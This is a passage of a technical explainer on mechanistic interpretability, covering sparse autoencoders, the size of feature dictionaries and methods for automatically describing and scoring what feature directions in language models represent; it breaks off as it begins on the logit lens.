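# Attributing meaning to large numbers of feature directions in a neural network

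## What feature directions are and why there are so many

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes on them to predict the next word. Attributing meaning to feature directions means describing in words what patterns in these lists represent. For example, one combination of numbers might grow large whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained neural networks compute. Since 2023, researchers have had methods that automatically extract thousands or millions of such patterns from language models. These methods number the patterns but don't name them, so a person or, more often, another language model has to work out what each one represents, and the answer then has to be checked.

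### Activations and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a vector passes up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the earlier layers' outputs. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The values that a network computes on a given input are its activations. For example, the residual stream after layer 12 on the word "bridge" is one activation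 vector.

A direction is a vector in that same space. An activation can contain more or less of it, much as a walk to the north-east contains some northward travel. Early evidence that directions might correspond to concepts came from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if the space had a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reviews this and similar findings and gives a reason to expect them. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step if the previous layer stores it as a direction.

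The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is how strongly the text expresses concept $i$, and $a_i$ is that concept's direction. They point out that people often run a second claim together with this one, namely that a linear readout can recover each $z_i$ from $x$. The vector that does the recovering need not equal $a_i$. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap, yet a readout along (1, −0.75) returns exactly the amount of "cat", because its product with the "happy" direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. One concept can therefore have a direction that writes it and a different direction that reads it.

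### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer at a point where the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but many respond to several different things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity makes it hard to assign a meaning to a single neuron or to a connection between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, as *Zoom In* notes.

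There is even less reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to be readable. Layers read from and write to the stream only through linear maps, so in principle one could rotate the stream, adjust the layers to match, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Some researchers still defend neurons as units of description, but the search for better units has mostly moved to directions.

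The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes features with nearby directions look slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, because they are then seldom active together.

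Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by training tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

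Garg and colleagues (2026) show that if at most $k$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ features so that linear readouts can recover them all approximately. For a fixed $k$, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that this construction can hold. They also prove that the dependence on $k$ has to be nearly quadratic, so doubling the number of simultaneously active features takes about four times the dimensions. Rare features are therefore easier to fit than common ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, similarly suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own.

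Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on either of two features, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features, even though the example involves no superposition. This was one reason they gave up on building models with readable neurons and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

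### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's stored activations while leaving the model itself alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector $c$:

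$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity so that the SAE reconstructs each activation from few features. The loss in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes this form when each $d_i$ has length one. Raising the weight $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

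In a small example, the three-dimensional activation is $x$ = (3, 1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has four features. The encoder vectors equal the decoder directions, every encoder bias is −0.1, and $c$ is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Product with x | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.84 | 0 |

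The decoder adds the two active features: 2.9 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.14, 1.52). The squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the sparsity term is 0.01 × 4.8 = 0.048, for a total loss of 0.068. Feature 2 lies across the second and third coordinates, so neither coordinate alone would have isolated it. Feature 1 may be active on French text and feature 2 on contracts, and the token may have come from a French lease, but training produces only four numbered vectors, with no description of what they represent.

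The reconstruction falls slightly short of the original, giving 2.9 instead of 3. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this shrinkage in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* as a systematic fault of penalizing the size of activations. Newer SAEs avoid it by penalizing or fixing the *number* of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes those below a learned threshold.

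The resulting directions may not be the model's own units. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call them "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model supposedly represents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers some theoretical support for treating them as the model's units. It proves that, if features occur in rich enough combinations, a dictionary with even one entry fewer than the true one must sometimes use twice as many features to describe an input. But that result assumes perfect reconstruction, and Templeton and colleagues reported only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. It therefore seems safer to treat SAE features as candidates for the model's units.

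Other methods also produce candidate directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect a chosen property from activations, and a linear probe's weights form a direction. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's output, often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text. Probes and steering vectors take fewer resources to make than SAEs, and researchers name them after a concept chosen beforehand, though the name may be wrong. Principal components, like SAE features, come without names, and they appear to be harder to describe. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that automated descriptions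 fitted SAE features better than principal components, random directions or individual coordinates, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer of the small model they tested.

### The size of the dictionaries

The first dictionaries were already much larger than the layers they described. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Two common sizes today are "16k", or 16,384 features for one layer (Neuronpedia, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*), and "256k", or 262,144. McDougall and colleagues trained both sizes on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and versions with up to a million features on selected layers. Only 10 to 150 features are active on a typical token. In its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card, Google recommends 64k or 256k for ordinary use.

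The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 33,554,432 features, all for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. About 65% were "dead", meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million to describe.

Researchers choose these totals, so they are not counts of the concepts in a model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same activations. A larger dictionary is not always better. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16K and 65K dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that the larger one preserved the model's performance less consistently when it replaced attention outputs. They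 suspect that it split good features into less consistent fragments.

People cannot feasibly interpret this many features by hand. If a person needs ten minutes to look through a feature's activating examples and write a phrase, a single dictionary of 262,144 features for one layer would take about 43,700 hours, or 21 working years. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides an 80K dictionary for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, some 5.2 million features in all, which would take one person about 420 working years. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers together, reduce duplication across layers but still have hundreds of thousands of features.

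### Two things "this direction means X" can claim

The claim that a direction means X can be a claim that X in the text activates it, or that the direction, when active, makes the model do X. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines both strictly. The observational claim requires the unit to activate on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The interventional claim requires the unit to be part of the causal path by which the concept affects the model's behaviour.

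A description of a feature's input can differ from a description of its effect and still be consistent with it. For example, one feature studied by Cunningham and colleagues activates almost exclusively on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token. "Apostrophes" describes the feature's input, and "predicts the s in *let's*" describes its effect. "Apostrophes" is also too broad, since other features activate on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Someone who looked only at the strongest activating examples could easily miss this.

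In an SAE, the two claims correspond roughly to the encoder and the decoder. The encoder vector determines what activates a feature, while the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the residual stream and therefore which output tokens it makes more likely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares both vectors with the model's vocabulary and warns that some features match no recognizable token on either side. Such a feature may instead change which earlier positions the model attends to, which a list of words would not show.

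### The first automated descriptions

Automated description began with neurons, a few months before the first large SAE results. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of the older GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received text excerpts with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

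In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored badly, and that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had scores of at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a looser standard and counts 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance in their activity. Polysemantic neurons are presumably part of the reason so many descriptions were poor, since no short phrase covers both citations and Korean. SAE features were better suited to the same procedure, which Cunningham and colleagues adopted almost unchanged.

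The procedure also tested only the first claim, about what activates a neuron, and not the second, about what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the activating texts would look identical either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested GPT-4's descriptions against both claims. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates as accounts of what activates a neuron, and little or no causal efficacy.

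## From activating texts to a first description

Delphi is an open-source library that adapts OpenAI's procedure for GPT-2's neurons to whole SAE dictionaries. It uses a language model to describe what a feature's activating texts have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi's pipeline and measure the effect of most of its settings. They mainly used SAEs with 16,384 or 131,072 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

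### Collecting the activations

Delphi first runs the model over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, in chunks of 256 tokens. It passes the activations at the chosen layer through the SAE's encoder and records which features are active at each position and how strongly. With 131,072 features, a full table for one layer would have 1.3 trillion entries. But only about 30 to 66 features are active on the average token, depending on the layer, so only about 300 to 660 million entries are nonzero.

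Many features hardly appear in a sample of this size. Their share depends on the corpus, the length of the chunks and the size of the dictionary:

| Features in the dictionary | Corpus | Chunk length | Active about 200 times or fewer | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,072 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
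| 16,384 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 10% | – |

Two hundred activations in 10 million tokens is one per 50,000 tokens. In the larger dictionary, about 39,000 features per layer activate that often or less, and about half of those never activate in the sample. Nearly all of these silent features do activate on the Pile, another large text collection that is closer to the SAEs' training data, so most of them are not dead. The web sample probably just lacks the kinds of text they respond to.

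Longer chunks also help. At 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, the share of silent features falls from 15% to 5%. Paulo and colleagues don't say why, but presumably some features activate only when the chunk includes an earlier part of the document. They suspect that the larger dictionary has more rare features because it learned more features specific to its training data. If a third of a dictionary's features activate too rarely to describe, a different corpus and longer chunks are therefore worth trying before giving up on them.

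Some features can be described without an explainer. EleutherAI, the research group that develops Delphi, proposed a filter that finds them with little compute in a July 2024 report on an earlier version of the pipeline. The filter flags a feature if twenty or fewer distinct tokens make up the top 80% of its activations. It then puts each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checks whether the feature is still active. If it is, the context makes no difference and the tokens can serve as the description. A substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test.

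### Prompting the explainer

For each feature, Delphi picks 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active token anywhere in the window. It puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their activations after the text. One demonstration example in the prompt reads `and he was <<over the moon>> to find`, followed by the values 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". Two more mark "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer for all three is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

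The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its instructions are to summarize the pattern, keep the description short, ignore uninformative examples and avoid listing several possible interpretations. The last instruction keeps descriptions tidy, but it also makes the explainer more likely to give a single phrase when a feature has two unrelated meanings.

Paulo and colleagues varied these settings on a test set of more than 500 features. They judged each variant partly by detection, in which a second model uses only the description to distinguish activating texts from others ("Scoring a description" covers this and related tests). A random description scores 0.51, about the same as guessing.

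| Setup | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Standard: 40 examples, activations listed, Llama 70B | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.71 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 |
| No activations listed | 0.73 |
| Explainer reasons step by step first | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 |
| A person as explainer | 0.74 |

A much smaller explainer does worse, and so does a prompt with only ten examples, but the other settings barely change the scores. Scores vary far more between features, with the middle half falling between 0.63 and 0.85 in the standard setup. The human explainer described only 100 features, and nobody tuned the prompt for Claude, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, two strong models and a human scored about the same, which suggests that the evidence or the features limited the scores, rather than the explainer's ability.

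Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to describe features badly when they depend on more text than the 32-token excerpts contain. For example, a feature that tracks who is speaking in a long dialogue might look random in these excerpts. Longer excerpts would mean fewer examples per prompt or a more expensive explainer.

Extra information or reasoning doesn't reliably help the explainer. EleutherAI tried adding step-by-step reasoning and the tokens that each feature makes more likely in the model's output, but scores did not improve significantly. The explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions.

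### Which examples to show

A feature is typically active at very different strengths on different texts, so the 40 examples can be the strongest ones or come from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues compared the strongest examples with a random sample and with a sample that took equal numbers from each tenth of the range. The strongest examples gave a median detection score of 0.72, and both wider samples gave 0.74. The gap was slightly larger on fuzzing, a similar test at the level of single tokens, where the strongest examples scored 0.73 and the wider samples 0.76 and 0.77. The strongest examples scored highest on a third measure, which is based on the similarity between the description and the texts.

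Choosing between the strongest examples and a sample from the whole activation range makes little difference on average, but it changes the kind of mistake. Descriptions written from the strongest examples are better at excluding texts where the feature is inactive, but they miss more of the texts where it is weakly active, and their accuracy drops faster as activations weaken. The scoring favors the wider sample because it draws ten test texts from each tenth of the range. EleutherAI got a similar result on GPT-2 and pointed out that a description should do better when the test texts come from the same distribution as the examples used to write it. Someone who only cares about strong activations might reasonably prefer the strongest examples.

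An explainer can describe a particular feature badly whether it is given the feature's strongest examples or a sample from the whole range of activations. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B is active on words about buffers and on similar-looking words, including "buff" and the name "Buffy". When the explainer was given the strongest examples, its description mentioned only buffers as things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given a sample from the whole range, its description also included the "buff" words, and the score rose to 0.93.

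For a feature in layer 32, sampling examples from the whole activation range produced a worse description than using the strongest examples. The strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote that "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession", which scored 0.54, barely better than a random description.

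Both errors can arise on the same feature. In a simpler example from EleutherAI, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs in 100 texts: 40 times after "don't", 20 times after "won't" and 40 times elsewhere.

| Description | Texts it picks out | Correct | Activating texts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 40 | 40 | 20 |
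| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the feature is most active after "don't", the 40 strongest examples may all read "don't stop", and the explainer will describe only that phrase. A wider sample would include "won't stop", but the explainer might then describe the feature as the word "stop", which all the examples share. Nothing in the prompt would contradict that description, because Delphi gives its explainer only activating examples and no texts that contain "stop" without activating the feature.

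Descriptions take little compute to write, so one remedy is to write one of each kind and keep whichever scores better. This would have chosen correctly for both the "buff" feature and the food feature. However, scoring would then take more compute than writing, and the remedy wouldn't help when both descriptions are wrong, as they easily could be for "stop".

### Agents that test their own guesses

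An explainer that could run its own experiments might detect the mistake by writing a sentence with "please stop", running it through the model and seeing that the feature doesn't activate. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that runs such experiments. The agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts on the results. GPT-5 performs every role in the loop.

SAGE writes four hypotheses about a feature's meaning, based on the feature's ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE dictionaries with automated descriptions. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text and measures the feature's activation on it. It then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text. When every hypothesis has been settled or the turns run out, SAGE combines the accepted ones into a description, which can have several parts to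 cover a feature with two meanings.

One of its cases closely resembles the "stop" example. Neuronpedia described a feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Neuronpedia linked another feature, from Gemma 2 2B, to locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed that this feature responds to such code in several programming languages, and found that it did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

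Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten random features from each of four layers in three models, 120 features in all. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both. They used two measures:

- **Generative accuracy** is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation.
- **Predictive accuracy** is the correlation between the activations that a model predicts from the description and the real ones, on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

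Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, while predictive accuracy was 0.71 and 0.64. The larger gain was in generative accuracy, which, like SAGE's own loop, involves writing a text and checking whether the feature responds strongly. The gain in predictive accuracy, which uses texts from across the activation range, was modest. SAGE's descriptions seem to capture mainly what activates a feature strongly, and less of what activates it weakly. Starting from the strongest examples may reinforce this.

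*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested repeated revision on more features, but its main result is weaker than it looks. For each feature, an agent wrote one description from the strongest examples and then revised it in up to four rounds. It then ranked the original against the best description from each round on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

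But four revisions competed against one original, so a revision would win 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini's result therefore matches chance, and Claude's is roughly consistent with chance, given that it is based on only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the revisions from any single round. Individual cases are more persuasive. For instance, the agent found that a feature first described as "knowledge and understanding" in texts about technology responds to informal French.

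More deliberate use of negative tests seems to help. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that requires its descriptions to pass tests on near misses, which are texts that lie just outside the described concept and should not activate the feature. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91% and SAGE 78% on a measure that combines activation on the expected texts with lack of activation on the near misses. DAFI has an advantage because it revises its descriptions against this same measure, but the measure does penalize descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

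### Models that read the direction itself

All of these methods infer what a feature means from texts. Another approach is to insert the direction into a language model and have the model generate a description of it. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, introduced this approach for internal representations in general, and other researchers soon applied it to SAE features. In the version Paulo and colleagues describe, the researcher prompts the model for the meaning of a placeholder word and inserts the feature into the residual stream at the placeholder's position. The model then continues the text as if the word had the feature's meaning. This method doesn't require a corpus or a second model.

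Without training, however, the answers can be very poor. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted SAE directions into a Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained for this task, and its answers agreed with reference descriptions for only 1% to 3% of features. They used a single prompt for this test, and other prompts might do better. To improve the answers, they trained the model for the task.

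Their prompt ends with "The target concept is:". At its last four token positions, they add the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector at one of those positions, $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four original vectors. With the default $\alpha$ = 0.2, the addition is about a fifth as long as the vectors it modifies. The model is then trained to complete the sentence with the feature's Neuronpedia description. Training changes only the layers above the insertion point, so the space in which the direction was defined stays the same.

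Meng and colleagues had to filter Neuronpedia's descriptions heavily before training on them. They checked 200 random features by hand from a dictionary of 262,144 features for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of these, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. The description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct description. The researchers therefore had a language model select good pairs of features and descriptions, and trained on 12,000 to 48,000 pairs per dictionary.

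They tested the model on features it had not seen in training, again using only those that passed the filter. A judge model decided whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. For layer 16 of the 27B model, agreement rose from 1.6% without training to 36% with 1,500 training pairs and 52% with 48,000. Results were worse in later layers, where fewer layers remain to process the inserted direction, and in smaller models. Agreement was 27% near the top of the 27B model and only about 5% near the top of the 1B model.

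The trained model also transferred to a different dictionary for the same layer, with 64% agreement. This could save a lot of work by avoiding a corpus run for each new dictionary on a familiar layer. Transfer between models worked less well. With a linear map between their activation spaces, the 27B model could describe features from the 4B model with 33% agreement, compared with 38% for a 4B model trained on its own features.

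These percentages say less about accuracy than they might seem to. The judge accepts a description if it is a subset or superset of the reference, so "stop" and "stop after *don't*" would count as agreeing. The references themselves come from strongest examples, and the model may learn their errors. The filter also removed most of the dictionary before testing began. Nothing stops the trained model from writing a fluent phrase for a feature that has no coherent pattern, and users would have no examples in front of them to warn them. (Natural language autoencoders, a related method that needs no reference descriptions, come up in "Telling a bad description from a bad direction".)

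In some cases the trained model gave a better description than the reference. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activated it most was always "forever", which was the model's answer.

### Training on whether the description works

Training a model to imitate existing descriptions can't reliably produce better ones. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also inserts the direction into a language model and begins by training on Neuronpedia's descriptions, for 10,000 to 40,000 features per layer. It then switches the training signal to whether texts written from a description activate the feature.

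For each of 5,000 to 10,000 further features, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions. A second model writes four short texts from each candidate. The candidate's score is the highest activation on any of them:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t)$$

where $T(e)$ is the set of four texts written from description $e$ and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower. For example, if the six scores are 40, 38, 30, 12, 0 and 0, the method pairs the 40 with the 30. The 38 is too close to count as worse, and the zeros would make the choice too easy.

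Direct preference optimization then adjusts the explainer to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers run the whole procedure twice, and the improved explainer writes the candidates in the second round. One description changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to HTML tags for a table footnote, and then to the opening and closing tags for superscript. None of the texts written from the first two descriptions activated the feature strongly enough to count, but all of the texts written from the third did.

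He and colleagues tested 300 unseen features in each of six layers. They compared SAEExplainer's descriptions with Neuronpedia's defaults, written by GPT-4o mini, and with newer ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives generative accuracy in percent.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Better of GPT-5 and Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
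| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

Most of the improvement over the default descriptions in the 8B and 9B models comes from using a stronger explainer. Training adds another 3 to 9 points, which is respectable for a model with 8 to 27 billion parameters. But generative accuracy is nearly the same as the training signal, even though the two use different prompts. Even the best descriptions fail to produce strong activation about half the time.

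A small test with people is more independent. Three annotators each used the descriptions of 50 features to identify which of two similar texts strongly activates the feature, when the other doesn't activate it at all. On average, they were right for 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the default ones, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

The training signal probably makes descriptions narrower. The score takes the maximum over four texts, so a description can do well by naming only what activates the feature most. When the researchers raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions matched the feature's effect on the model's output less well. They attribute this to a preference for high-activation descriptions that cover less of the feature's meaning.

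SAEExplainer described one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles produced an activation of 12.4, four times the highest value on record. GPT-5 had described the same feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that description did not activate it. SAEExplainer found a strong trigger, but the test doesn't show whether the feature also responds weakly to other things. Descriptions written from the strongest examples have the same weakness.

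No one has yet shown how these newer methods compare with a single prompt containing examples from the whole range of activation strengths. For their baseline, SAGE and SAEExplainer both used Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are based on the strongest examples. Part of their advantage might disappear if they were compared with descriptions based on Delphi's wider samples.

### What descriptions cost

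Writing descriptions with a single prompt is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup costs $200 per million features, or about $52 for a dictionary of 262,144. This estimate may be too low. Their scoring estimates imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B, and at that price the 1,280 tokens of example text per feature would alone cost about $114 for the same dictionary. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimates $160 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

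Agents use far more tokens. Liu and colleagues measured 796,000 per feature for SAGE and 758,000 for DAFI, compared with roughly 1,000 for one of EleutherAI's prompts. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million per feature when they gave it the same task without a budget. The table converts SAGE's token count into dollars at the 2024 prices implied by Paulo and colleagues' scoring estimates.

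| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-4o mini | $0.00016 | $42 |
| Single prompt, Paulo and colleagues' estimate | $0.0002 | $52 |
| Single prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0034 | $890 |
| SAGE, at Llama 70B's price | $0.27 | $71,000 |
| SAGE, at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price | $2.49 | $652,000 |

The figures for SAGE are rough because they leave out the higher price of output tokens, which would raise them, and discounts for repeated prompts, which would lower them. Cheaper models would reduce the cost in every row, but an agent like SAGE would still use about 800 times as many tokens as a single prompt.

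Trained explainers instead use most of their compute at the start. Training SAEExplainer takes about 9 to 11 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU, for an 8B or 9B model, and about twice as long for a 27B model. After that, each description takes only a short generation. But SAEExplainer trains a separate explainer for each layer, and training used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The 10,000 features in the imitation stage all already had descriptions from a single prompt. For a dictionary of that size, training can improve the descriptions but hardly saves any work. Savings are more plausible for very large dictionaries, or where an explainer carries over to new dictionaries, as SAEVerbalizer's did.

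For most projects it makes sense to describe the whole dictionary with single prompts and use an agent only on the features that matter, which is roughly what EleutherAI recommended in 2024. At the prices above, running SAGE on 1,000 features would cost between $270 and $2,500. If those are the only features of interest, the project may also be able to skip the corpus run. DAFI can instead test which tokens activate a feature by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. In Liu and colleagues' test on 100 features, descriptions that started from this evidence scored 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples.

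## Finding out what a direction does to the model's output

Two features can respond to the same kind of text and still have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the color of grass in one word and found two features, A and B, that both seemed to stand for green. Both were in the middle layers and active on the same token of the prompt, and their strongest activating examples were similar pieces of code about the color green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A didn't change it. An explainer that saw only the activating texts would probably have described both features the same way.

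Some features are also much easier to describe by their effect than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues use the term "output feature" for a feature that causes an easily described change in what the model writes. They found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, but those texts have no simple pattern in common, and the description of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. To describe the inputs well, an explainer would have to work out which texts lead up to such a word, which is part of the model's own task of predicting the next word.

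### Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

The cheapest way to look for an effect is the logit lens, which needs one matrix multiplication and no text. At the end of a transformer, the model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. The logit lens applies this last step directly to a feature's decoder direction $d_i$:

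$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

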